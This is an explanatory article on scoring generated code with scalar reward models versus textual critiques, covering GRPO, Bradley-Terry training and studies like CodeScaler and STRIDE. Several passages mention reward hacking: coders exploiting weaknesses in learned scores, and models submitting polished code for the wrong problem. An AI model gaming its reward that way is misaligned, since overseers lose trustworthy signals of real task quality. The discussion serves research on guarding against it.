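# Scalar reward models for code generation compared with textual critiques

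## How generated code is scored and criticised

Large language models can write programs from a description in ordinary language. The programs often contain mistakes, so anyone who uses or trains such a model needs a way to judge its output. A *scalar reward model* is a second neural network that takes in a programming task and a candidate program and returns one number, higher for better programs. A *textual critic* is a language model that takes in the same task and program and writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Both are alternatives to running the program on tests, which is an older and simpler method.

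The model that writes the programs is called the *coder*, or the *policy* in reinforcement learning. Scores and critiques can both help a trained coder when it is used, and both can help train a better one. Which helps more is an experimental question, and the answer depends heavily on what the critique is compared with.

### One task and four kinds of feedback

Take a short exercise: write a Python function that checks whether every odd index of a list contains an odd number. (Python counts list positions from 0, so the odd indices are the second place, the fourth and so on.) Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, gave this exercise to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and printed the critique that their own critic wrote of its answer. The answer compared every number with its index. Odd places had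 to hold odd numbers, as the task demands, but even places also had to hold even numbers, which the task never asks for. In one line of Python the fault looks like this:

```python
all(n % 2 == i % 2 for i, n in enumerate(numbers))
```

A coder samples its output at random, so eight runs on the same prompt give eight programs, and perhaps only some have this fault. Suppose the exercise comes with four tests: the lists [2, 1, 4, 3], [8, 7], [4, 2, 6] and [1, 3, 5]. The faulty program gives the right answer on the first three. On the last it returns False because index 0 holds a 1, but the right answer is True because the only odd index holds a 3.

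A pass/fail bit is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so this program gets 0. A number that comes from running the code is an *execution reward*. Another execution reward is the share of tests passed, here three out of four, or 0.75. Programming contests use both. As Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *CodeScaler*, contests in the style of the informatics olympiads usually give points per test, while those in the style of the ICPC, the university championship, accept or reject the whole program. The share carries more detail but is easy to misread, because adding another test that the faulty program passes would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.8 without any change to its code.

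A scalar reward model scores a program without running it. Developers usually train the model on pairs of programs for the same task, using the Bradley-Terry loss, which pushes the better program's score above the worse one's. The raw score can be any real number and is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other programs for that task. For example, if a faulty program scores 2, the model has ranked it properly against a correct one only if the correct one scores higher than 2.

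The remaining form is the critique. Xie and colleagues' critic writes an analysis, then suggestions, then an overall judgement of "Correct" or "Incorrect", and is instructed not to supply the solution. For the odd-index exercise, the critic's analysis was that the program checks whether every number has the same parity as its index, although the task concerns only the odd indices. Its main suggestion was to check directly that the number at each odd index is odd, and its judgement was "Incorrect". Because this judgement is a pass/fail prediction, a critique of this design provides a binary score as well as written feedback.

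A textual critique can be partly wrong. In another of the printed examples, the program must count the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that have at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The coder's program counted each kind and added the totals, so it counted substrings that meet both conditions twice. The critique mentioned this overlap, but it also claimed mistakenly that the program skips some substrings. It recommended nested loops over all substrings, which would give the right total but more slowly.

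### What a score is for

*Best-of-N* uses scores to choose which program to submit. It samples N programs, scores each one, and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model that writes the code. It cannot find a correct program if the sample contains none, and it fails whenever the scorer gives a plausible but wrong program a higher score than the correct ones.

Scores can also be used to train the code-generating model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, each program receives a reward, and the model's weights are updated to make high-reward programs more likely. When the reward comes from a mechanical check such as a test suite, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI (2025) used this method to train DeepSeek-R1, a widely known reasoning model, with rewards for competition programming based on predefined test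 cases.

The algorithm in that work was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which recurs throughout research on code. For each task GRPO samples a group of K programs, obtains a reward R_i for each, and computes

```
A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_K)) / standard deviation(R_1, …, R_K)
```

A_i is the *advantage*, which measures how far program i scored above or below its group's average, in units of the group's spread. Training raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16, and Cao and He (2026) used groups of 8 in *ExecuCritic*.

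Suppose two of eight programs pass their tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that the model then learns nothing about the task from that group. The only remaining gradient comes from a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself.

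Standard GRPO gives every token (word fragment) of a program the same advantage, so it lowers the probability of a failing program's correct lines along with the faulty one. Working out which part caused the failure is called *credit assignment*.

In the formula, R_i can be a test result, the share of tests passed, or a learned score.

### What a critique is for

A textual critique cannot, as it stands, replace a scalar reward in training methods that subtract a mean reward, because it is not a number. Its most direct use is *critique-revision*, in which the coder receives the task, its own draft and the critique, and writes a new program. The loop can run for several rounds, and in Xie and colleagues' version it stops once the critic judges the program correct. The coder's weights do not change, so the method also works with commercial models that users can only query.

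Revision writes a new program, whereas best-of-N only chooses among existing ones, so revision can fix a wrong program or break a correct one. Xie and colleagues model this with p_cc, the probability that a correct program stays correct after a revision, and p_cw, the probability that a wrong program becomes correct. In one of their simulated cases, 10% of first drafts are correct, p_cc is 0.9 and p_cw is 0.3. After one round, the share of correct programs is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, and over many rounds it approaches 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. With a weaker critic (p_cc = 0.7, p_cw = 0.15), it approaches one third. These values are assumed, and the gains the researchers measured on hard problems are far smaller.

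A system can combine selection with revision. In Cao and He's system, the coder writes eight programs, the critic ranks them, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) executes the top three. If none passes, the coder receives the critique of the highest-ranked failure and writes a new batch, for at most three rounds.

To train a coder with critiques, developers have to convert the text into a training signal. They can train the coder to imitate programs that it revised after a critique, or translate the comments into rewards for particular tokens. Cao and He instead use a critic that writes a short diagnosis and then a verdict. The probability of a "pass" verdict serves as a score, and a weighted version of that score enters the GRPO advantage. The critique affects the coder's weights only through this score, although the coder also receives the text when it revises.

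The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the predecessor of GRPO, a critic is a network that predicts how much reward the policy can expect, and training measures each actual reward against that prediction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the word in this sense when it describes GRPO as doing without the critic model, which is typically as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this reduces memory use by one full set of model weights.

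A textual critic writes prose, and it can be trained with or without a network that predicts value. Xie and colleagues first trained theirs with PPO, which required such a network to estimate how useful each critique would be. The estimates were unstable, so they switched to GRPO and dropped the network.

### Why train a reward model when tests exist

Execution rewards are based on what a program does when it runs, while learned scores are estimates. The first argument for using learned scores is that problems with reliable tests are scarce. Zhu and colleagues worked from a collection of about 24,000 programming problems with verified tests, mostly from programming contests. Some synthetic collections have more than 400,000 problems each, but machine-made problems lack trusted reference solutions, which makes it hard to write tests that catch corner cases. The difference affected training,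 where an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.0% over four benchmarks with pass/fail rewards from the verified problems and 33.5% with rewards from KodCode, one of the synthetic collections.

Tests also take time. Zhu and colleagues compared their reward model with CURE, a method in which a model writes unit tests for each problem and then selects the program that passes the most. With eight candidates per problem, CURE took 3.20 seconds per question and the reward model took 0.31, excluding the time to generate the candidates, which both methods require. CURE spent about two thirds of its time writing the tests. Running them took roughly 1.1 seconds per question, so where tests already exist, the reward model is only three to four times as fast. Testing whole software projects can take much longer, because one run may involve installing the project's dependencies and executing its full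 test suite. Cao and He allowed up to 120 seconds of testing for each candidate.

Tests for correct output do not measure some qualities of code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have a security flaw, run slowly or be hard to understand. Cao and He list refactoring and documentation as tasks for which no ready test exists. An unfinished fragment in a code editor may not run at all. Developers sometimes measure similarity to a reference program instead, but this is unreliable because a correct program may look quite different from the reference, and a near copy may fail because of one wrong character.

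The argument against a learned score is that a code model trained on it will exploit its weaknesses. *Over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, occurs when training against an imperfect reward raises the score while true quality stalls or falls. DeepSeek-AI excluded neural reward models from training for mathematics, code and logic partly for this reason, and partly because retraining them takes more computation and complicates the process. It used them for general conversation, where no mechanical check was available, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. Masud and colleagues similarly advise developers to base the reward on execution wherever running the code takes few resources, and to use learned scores to refine that signal but never to offset a failed test.

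### Benchmarks and pass@1

Four benchmarks account for most of the results on scores and critiques:

- MBPP consists of short, basic Python exercises; MBPP+, the source of the odd-index task, adds stricter tests.
- CodeContests is a collection of difficult competitive programming problems.
- LiveCodeBench gathers recent contest problems, to reduce the chance that a model saw them in training.
- SWE-bench asks for a patch that resolves a real issue in a GitHub software project; its Lite version has 300 such tasks.

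The usual measure is *pass@1*, the share of problems that a single submitted program solves. It is a special case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, gives an unbiased way to estimate it from n samples of which c pass:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

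Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so two passes in eight samples give 0.25. With k = N the measure is also the upper limit for best-of-N, since no scorer can select a correct program that the coder never wrote. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) cautions that all such figures depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

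The benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder without any feedback had a pass@1 of 77.8% on MBPP+, 30.5% on LiveCodeBench and 7.9% on CodeContests.

### Three comparisons behind one claim

The claim that written feedback helps a coding model can refer to three different comparisons, which summaries often conflate. One compares written feedback with no feedback. On CodeContests, one revision with Xie and colleagues' trained critic raised pass@1 from 7.88% to 11.76%. This is the easiest of the three comparisons in which to show a gain, because the coding model gets a second attempt and the critic uses additional computation.

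When the coder revised its code using the raw unit-test output, pass@1 was 8.97%. Revising with the critique also beat this score, even though the critic had no access to the tests. In this comparison, however, the test output guided a revision and was not a training reward. Comparing text with an *execution reward* requires testing whether a coder learns more in training with a critic than from the pass/fail result alone. Cao and He ran that experiment, using the critic to supplement the tests. A gain there means that the pass/fail result left out useful information, but a scalar score might also have supplied it. Zhu and colleagues also report better coders than pass/fail rewards produced, using a reward model that writes no text.

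Neither of the CodeContests gains shows whether textual critiques work better than a learned score, because neither comparison included a scalar reward model. Testing that requires replacing the critic with a scalar reward model while keeping the coder, the data and the budget fixed. Cao and He's experiments include this kind of substitution. Even then, the critic and the reward model differ in more than the form of their output, because a critic that writes a diagnosis before its verdict uses more computation on each program than a network that returns a number immediately.

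## What a single score leaves out: two faulty programs with the same reward

Consider a task that asks how many distinct three-digit even numbers one can form from a list of digits. The first digit must not be zero, and a number may use a digit only as often as the list contains it. From [0, 2, 2] one can form 202 and 220, so the answer is 2. The task and the first of the two bugs below come from *SCOPE* (2026), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who train a textual critic for code. A correct solution and two faulty ones fit on a line each:

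```python
# correct
len({p for p in permutations(digits, 3) if p[0] != 0 and p[2] % 2 == 0})
# program A
len({p for p in permutations(digits, 3) if p[2] % 2 == 0})
# program B
len({p for p in product(digits, repeat=3) if p[0] != 0 and p[2] % 2 == 0})
```

Program A has no check on the first digit, so it also counts 022 and returns 3. Program B has the check but uses `product`, which can reuse entries from the list, instead of `permutations`, which uses each entry at most once. B therefore also counts 200 and 222 and returns 4. The repairs are unrelated, since A needs one more condition and B needs a different function.

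If [0, 2, 2] is the only test, both programs get a reward of 0. A second test, [1, 2, 3, 4], has the answer 12. A passes because its bug only affects lists that contain a zero, while B returns 32 and fails. The share of tests passed is now 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but neither score identifies the bug, and the ranking depends on which tests were written. A third test, [0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2], has the answer 4. B passes because the list has three copies of each digit, while A returns 8 and fails. Both programs now pass one test in three, so the share no longer distinguishes them.

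### One penalty for every bug

Suppose a coding model in GRPO training writes eight programs for this task: two correct ones, three copies of A and three of B. The correct programs each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the faulty ones about −0.58, whichever bug they have. The updates for A and B still differ, because each penalty lowers the probability of that program's own text, but neither penalty indicates what the model should have written instead.

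*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO's equal treatment of every token from the algorithm's definition. When the only reward comes at the end, sample i adds the term A_i · ψ_i to the update, where A_i is a single number and ψ_i is the direction in weight space that would make the whole sample more likely. B's check on the first digit is correct, but the update penalizes it as heavily as `product`.

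If the reward is instead the share of two tests passed, the correct programs get 1, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0, and their advantages are +1.44, +0.16 and −1.12. A scores slightly above the group's average, so training makes it a little more likely even though it is wrong.

The two rewards differ most when no program is correct. Pass/fail then gives all eight programs the same reward, so the task produces no update. If four are copies of A and four are copies of B, rewarding the share of tests passed gives A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, so the coder learns to prefer A's leading-zero bug. That could be progress if A is a step toward a correct program, but B is just as close to one.

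### How much information a test result carries

Information theory puts a limit on what a pass/fail result can convey. If a program passes with probability p, the average information in the result is its entropy, in bits:

```
H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p)
```

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information when the coder's pass rate is 50%, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.29 bits at 5%. The average falls because a failure adds little information when the coder nearly always fails the task.

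*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second loss of information, which comes from grouping the programs. A group of eight has a 90% chance of containing at least one pass and one failure when the pass rate is 25%, and a 66% chance when it is 12.5%. The paper's formula gives 34% at a pass rate of 5%, so about two thirds of the groups on such a task produce no update.

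Their remedy keeps the binary reward. When most attempts at a task fail, the coder restarts from the opening of a successful attempt, and when most succeed, it restarts from the opening of a failed one. Both kinds of restart push the pass rate towards 50%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way on software repair reached the ordinary method's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, in 66 hours instead of 133. The 32-billion-parameter model also got there faster, but its best score was no higher (42.2% against 42.6%). So at least some of the waste in pass/fail training comes from tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model, and it can be reduced without written feedback.

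Entropy is also only an upper bound on how much information a score carries about the program. A faulty test that passes or fails at random has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about the program. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the equivalent for preference labels, which record a person's choice between two outputs and are often used to train reward models. If the person ignores the outputs, the labels can split evenly and reach maximum entropy, while the mutual information between label and quality (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is zero. A two-hundred-word critique likewise has far more entropy than a test result, but all of it may be wrong.

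### The formal argument in STRIDE

*STRIDE* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) states the complaint against scalar rewards most explicitly. It covers step-by-step reasoning, mostly in mathematics. One model solves problems in steps, and a second, the verifier, comments on each step and marks it correct or incorrect.

The argument has two parts. Let R be the reward and Z the ideal guidance, meaning the correct steps. Then

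```
I(R; Z) ≤ H(R) ≤ 1 bit   (for a binary reward)
```

where I(R; Z) is mutual information. Repairing the many possible errors takes far more than one bit, they argue, so the reward cannot supply enough. They also argue that the space of solutions has a much higher dimension than a single number, so any scoring must give many different solutions the same score.

The inequality is correct, but it is an elementary property of mutual information and shows less than the name "rate-distortion analysis" suggests. Rate-distortion theory concerns the fewest bits needed to reconstruct something to a given accuracy. Applying it here would require a measure of how bad an imperfect repair is, and STRIDE's appendix neither defines one nor calculates how many bits a repair needs. That number may be small, depending on what the coder can work out alone. For example, if the coder has already narrowed its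 mistake to either a missing first-digit check or the wrong function, one bit is enough to identify which.

Programs and written solutions are finite strings over a finite vocabulary, so a real-valued score could in principle give each one a different number. The dimension argument therefore fails as stated. Pass/fail rewards give programs A and B the same score because they have only two possible values.

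An example in the appendix gives two wrong next steps for the equation 2x + 5 = 13: writing 2x = 13 + 5 and jumping straight to x = 3. Both steps score 0.2 but receive different comments. The equal scores are stipulated, since no trained model produced them. The comment on the second step is also a weak example of what text can add, because it objects only to the missing intermediate steps and overlooks the wrong answer, which should be x = 4.

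The experiments are better evidence than the theory. When the solver fails a problem on every attempt, STRIDE has it restart partway through a failed solution with the verifier's comments in view, and rewards it only for the correctness of the final answer. An ablation on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, separates the restarts from the comments:

| Where the solver restarts | Verifier's comments shown | Score on MATH-500 |
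|---|---|---|
| No restarts (ordinary GRPO) | No | 74.6 |
| First step marked wrong | No | 74.8 |
| First step marked wrong | Yes | 78.5 |
| Every step up to the first marked wrong | No | 79.1 |
| Every step up to the first marked wrong | Yes | 84.6 |

The comments add 3.7 points with one restart point and 5.5 with several. Restarting from several points without comments scores 4.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO, so a little under half of the full gain does not depend on the comments. That part still requires the position of the first error, which comes from the verifier but fits in a single integer. Extra computation does not explain the result, since GRPO reached at most 75.2 with the same 40 hours of training.

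STRIDE also compares text with learned scores. An earlier method, TANGO, trains the same kind of verifier but converts its comments into a score for each step. TANGO reached 81.4 on MATH-500, so scores for individual steps gave about two thirds of STRIDE's gain over GRPO. STRIDE takes the GRPO and TANGO figures for this model from TANGO's paper. The differences were smaller with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, where GRPO averaged 32.3 over five mathematics benchmarks, TANGO 33.5 and STRIDE 36.0. The only test involving code was CRUXEval, in which models predict how short Python functions behave rather than write programs. STRIDE beat TANGO on it by 5.6 points with the first model and 0.7 with the Llama model.

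### What pass-against-fail training does not teach

A scalar reward model returns a real number, so its output is not limited to one bit. It could score A at 1.2 and B at −0.4. Whether the difference means anything depends on how developers trained the model.

Suppose every training pair compares a program that passes with one that fails. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is −log σ(s_pass − s_fail), where s is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two of these pairs compare the same correct program with faulty programs A and B. If the correct program scores 3, A scores 1 and B scores −2, the differences are 2 and 5, and the total loss for the two pairs is about 0.13. If A and B swap scores, the total stays the same. No pair compares two faulty programs, so the loss doesn't depend on which one scores higher.

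A trained network will still rank faulty programs against each other. It may score those that resemble correct programs higher, which would often be sensible, but the training pairs don't test this ranking.

For best-of-N, the gap is harmless as long as the sample contains a correct program and the reward model ranks it first. It matters more in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. If four copies of A score 0.31 and four copies of B score 0.30, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 10 and 0. When every program in a group fails, a difference that the reward model was never trained to get right can therefore produce a full-sized update, whereas a pass/fail reward would produce none. Developers can reduce the problem by training on pairs of failing programs in which one passes more tests, although those rankings still depend on which tests are chosen.

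### Replies on behalf of the single number

A ranking is enough to choose among finished programs. An explanation of A's bug does not help a system that is about to discard A. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) applies this distinction in a method for improving prompts, vector drawings and molecules. In each round, an evaluator compares a new candidate with the best so far and returns one bit and a written explanation. The method uses the bit to choose which candidate to keep, and gives the explanation to the language model that writes the next one.

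They also argue that text can guide editing as a gradient guides numerical optimisation, by indicating a direction. A search that receives only scores has to try directions blindly, and in their analysis the amount of search required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof makes idealised assumptions about feedback quality, and they present it as motivation rather than a guarantee for real text.

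Another reply is that training never depends on one result, and errors show up statistically across many samples. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves a precise version of this. When several samples in a group begin with the same tokens, their advantages add up on the shared part, as if each shared stretch had its own reward, equal to the average reward of the samples that contain it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all the tokens in the group.

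For example, the eight programs above all begin with the same few tokens and then split at the function name. Of the five that continue with `permutations`, two pass, so that choice has an average reward of 0.4 and an average advantage of +0.35. All three that continue with `product` fail, so that choice gets −0.58. The five `permutations` programs split again at the condition, where checking the first digit gets +1.73 and omitting the check gets −0.58. Comparing programs within the group therefore identifies both bugs, even though each reward is only zero or one. This is compatible with the result of Mishra and colleagues, because every token within one program still gets the same advantage, and differences between choices appear only when advantages are summed over programs.

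The same example shows the method's limits. B's correct check on the first digit still gets −0.58, because no passing program shares B's opening. If the programs used different variable names from the start, the shared stretch would end at the first name. If no sample passed, there would be no contrast to add up. Sullivan and Koller report that shared openings are common in practice, but they measured this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

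The number of bits in a training signal may also be a poor measure of its usefulness. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, reinforcement learning on single rewards often improves a language model within tens to thousands of steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually works less well, even though it provides a signal at every token. The essay suggests that this is because the few bits in a reward all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in next-token prediction concern incidental wording. It also notes that reinforcement learning works this way only when the model can already do the task some of the time, so the argument does not extend to tasks where every attempt fails.

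Text helps only if it is true and the coder can use it. Telling the coder that program A reuses digits would send it to repair a part that already works. STRIDE shows how much accuracy matters. Its verifier located errors correctly 8% of the time early in training and 68% by the end, as judged by GPT-5. With a verifier frozen at the start, the solver scored 75.2 on MATH-500, barely above the 74.6 of ordinary GRPO. The bad comments did little damage because the reward depended only on the final answer, so a misleading comment that led only to failures produced no update. On whether the coder can use the text, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) reports that the benefit of training on error messages grew with the size of the model.

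The last reply is that a critic that reads only the task and the draft, as the one in SCOPE does, has no new evidence about the program. Running program A on [0, 2, 2] would provide some, by showing that the output is 3. The critique comes entirely from the two texts, the critic's own weights and the randomness of sampling, so an able enough coder could reach the same conclusion by rereading its draft.

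A critique can be useful even without outside evidence, because the critic may know things that the coder does not, and noticing a missing check is often easier than remembering to write it. The lack of outside evidence is a reason to prefer running tests, but not a reason to prefer a scalar reward model that reads the same task and program, since that model has no outside evidence either.

### Between a number and a critique

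Feedback can take many forms between a single number and free prose. The task above has five requirements: three digits, a first digit other than zero, an even last digit, no digit used more often than the list allows, and no number counted twice. The table shows what several kinds of feedback would contain for the two programs when tested on [0, 2, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4].

| Feedback | Program A | Program B |
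|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result of each test | fail, pass | fail, fail |
| Output on [0, 2, 2], where 2 is right | 3 | 4 |
| Broad error class | wrong answer | wrong answer |
| Narrow error class | missing condition | wrong function |
| One score per requirement | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Critique | "Exclude numbers that start with zero." | "Use each digit only as often as it appears." |

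An error class is a label from a fixed list. Eight equally likely classes would carry 3 bits, but that information is useful only if the classes make the right distinctions. Broad classes give the same label to every program that runs but returns a wrong number, whatever its bug, so they help mainly with crashes, timeouts and excessive memory use. The output on a failed test provides more information and is external evidence, but the coder still has to infer the cause from it.

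In this case, one score per requirement would give the coder most of the information in the critique. Five zeros and ones show which requirement each program breaks, provided the coder also sees the task. However, someone has to write tests for each requirement or train a model to judge them. The choice of scores also has to suit the purpose. Scores for correctness, speed and readability are useful for other reasons but would not separate A from B.

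Most of this detail is lost if the feedback is combined into a single reward again. A and B each meet four of the five requirements, so both average 0.8, and standard GRPO would give them the same advantage. To keep the distinction, a developer has to show the coder the separate scores when it revises, or change the training method so that different parts of the program receive different rewards.

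## CodeScaler: training and using a scalar reward model for code

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to give different parts of a program different rewards. It trained a small network to read a problem and a program and predict the test outcome. The paper called this network a critic in the reinforcement-learning sense, since it wrote no prose. Each outcome had a fixed reward: −1 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. Training subtracted the reward of a baseline program, which the coder wrote by always taking its most likely next token. It then multiplied each token's update by the probability that the critic gave to the true outcome at that token. Tokens where the critic best predicted the outcome therefore got the largest updates.

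On APPS, a collection of coding problems, a 770-million-parameter coder reached a pass@1 of 1.62% when every token had equal weight and 2.20% with the critic's weights. It had scored 2.00% before reinforcement learning, so training without the critic made it worse, and training with the critic added 0.2 percentage points. The reward still came from the tests, and the critic only distributed it among the tokens. After training, the critic was also used when every program failed the example tests in the problem statement. It chose the most promising failure and passed it to a repair model.

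In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on test results and used its scores, instead of the results themselves, as the reward in GRPO. Some of their training problems had only a few tests, so a wrong program could pass, and they expected the raw pass/fail results to be a noisy reward. On two in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems, models trained on the scores clearly beat models trained on the raw results. The evidence is a chart, which outsiders cannot check because the problem sets are private.

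Six months later, DeepSeek had changed its approach. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes running test cases for LeetCode problems because rule-based checks are harder to exploit. DeepSeek then excluded neural reward models from DeepSeek-R1's training on code.

### AceCodeRM and synthetic tests

Few coding problems come with good tests, so *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate them. The researchers took 124,000 questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one as a self-contained exercise with about 20 tests. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, write a solution to each question. They deleted every test that its solution failed, then every question with fewer than five tests remaining. This left about 87,000 questions and 1.38 million tests.

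This filter checks whether two language models agree, which is weaker than checking whether a test is correct. If both misread a question in the same way, the wrong tests stay. Filtering still raised the average score from 45.2 to 47.7 when Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 programs per problem and the reward model picked one.

To build training pairs, Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 programs per question from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and measured the share of tests, s, that each one passed. They kept a pair only if

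```
s_better > 0.8   and   s_better − s_worse > 0.4   and   s_worse > 0
```

A program that passes 17 of 20 tests (0.85) can therefore be the preferred program in a pair with one that passes 8 (0.4), although both are wrong. A program that passes all 20 cannot be paired with one that passes 14, because the gap is only 0.3. The last condition removes programs that pass no tests, since many of them fail because of a small syntax error or a missing package. As a result, the reward model never trains on code that does not parse.

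The rule produced about 300,000 pairs. The resulting model, AceCodeRM, is a 7-billion-parameter coding model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number.

AceCodeRM was useful for choosing among samples. Averaged over several benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.4 on a typical sample, 40.9 when it always took its most likely next token, and 49.3 when AceCodeRM chose among 64 samples. A perfect selector would have scored 72.3, so AceCodeRM closed a little over a third of the gap between a typical sample and the best one. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a stronger coder, selection raised the score only from 55.2 to 57.8, and slightly lowered it on the easy HumanEval benchmark.

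Training a coder on the scores gave mixed results. Zeng and colleagues trained three models, once with AceCodeRM's scores and once with a pass/fail reward from the synthetic tests:

| Starting model | Before training | AceCodeRM scores | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

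The learned score did better in one comparison, by 0.6 points, and clearly worse on the base model. There it also lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 28.7 to 25.7, below that of the untrained model. Zeng and colleagues attribute the worse results to potential reward hacking. This is plausible, but the final scores alone cannot confirm it, because a reward model that ranks programs badly could lead to the same scores.

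### How CodeScaler gets its training pairs

CodeScaler, published in 2026 by Zhu and colleagues (a different group from DeepSeek's), is an attempt to make a learned score good enough to replace tests in training. Its training pairs come from an ordinary reinforcement learning run of 250 steps, with eight programs per problem. The researchers used GRPO and pass/fail rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, on DeepCoder, the collection of about 24,000 verified problems. They discarded the programs from the first 100 steps. From the rest, they paired programs that passed every test with programs for the same problem that failed at least one, which gave 52,574 pairs.

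Programs from a training run suit this purpose because they vary in quality and contain the mistakes a coder makes while learning. Masud and colleagues warn that a learned scorer can drift as the models around it change, whereas a test result depends only on the program. Pairs from a coder in mid-training reduce that risk for the next coder of the same kind. Cao and He go further and keep training their critic on the coder's latest programs.

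CodeScaler also trains on pairs in which the worse program is a solution to a different, randomly chosen problem. Without them, a coder trained with the reward model might learn to submit a polished program that solves the wrong problem. The added pairs were equal to about 30% of the data, and raising the share to 50% gave no further improvement. On held-out programs that included mismatched ones, they raised AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good program outscores a randomly chosen bad one, from 0.911 to 0.990. Much of the gain presumably comes from the mismatched programs in the test set, so 0.990 is a poor guide to how well CodeScaler separates two serious attempts at the same problem.

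Zhu and colleagues trained CodeScaler on these pairs, starting from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose reward model that did well on several public benchmarks. They call this starting model SkyworkRM and also use it as a baseline.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

CodeScaler learns from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry loss. If r⁺ is the better program's score and r⁻ the worse one's, the probability P that the model gives to the right ranking, and the resulting loss, are:

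```
P = σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r⁺ − r⁻))
loss = −ln P
```

Scores of 5 and 3 have a gap of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. Scores of 1 and −1 give the same result because their gap is also 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss pushes hardest on pairs that the model gets wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the strength of the push as 1 − P:

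| Score gap | P | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### Why zero has no meaning, and how CodeScaler gives it one

The loss depends only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a problem would not change it. A score of 0 therefore does not mark the line between right and wrong programs or mean a 50% chance of passing. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), which also starts from the SkyworkRM checkpoint, compares Bradley-Terry training with the loss (σ(s) − r)², where s is the score and r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. That loss ties each score to an outcome, so a score of 0 means an estimated 50% chance of passing.

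The missing zero point does not matter in best-of-N, which needs only a ranking, or in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. It causes trouble when a response contains no valid program. A test suite fails such a response automatically, but a reward model may give a high score to broken code that looks plausible. CodeScaler therefore accepts a response only if it has a single block of code and that code parses as Python, which it checks without running the program. Every other response gets a reward of 0.

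That 0 has to be lower than the reward of any valid program, and raw scores can be negative. Zhu and colleagues solve this by passing each valid program's score z through ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. Consider a group of three valid programs with raw scores of 4, −1 and −3, and one invalid response:

| Response | Raw reward | Advantage | Mapped reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
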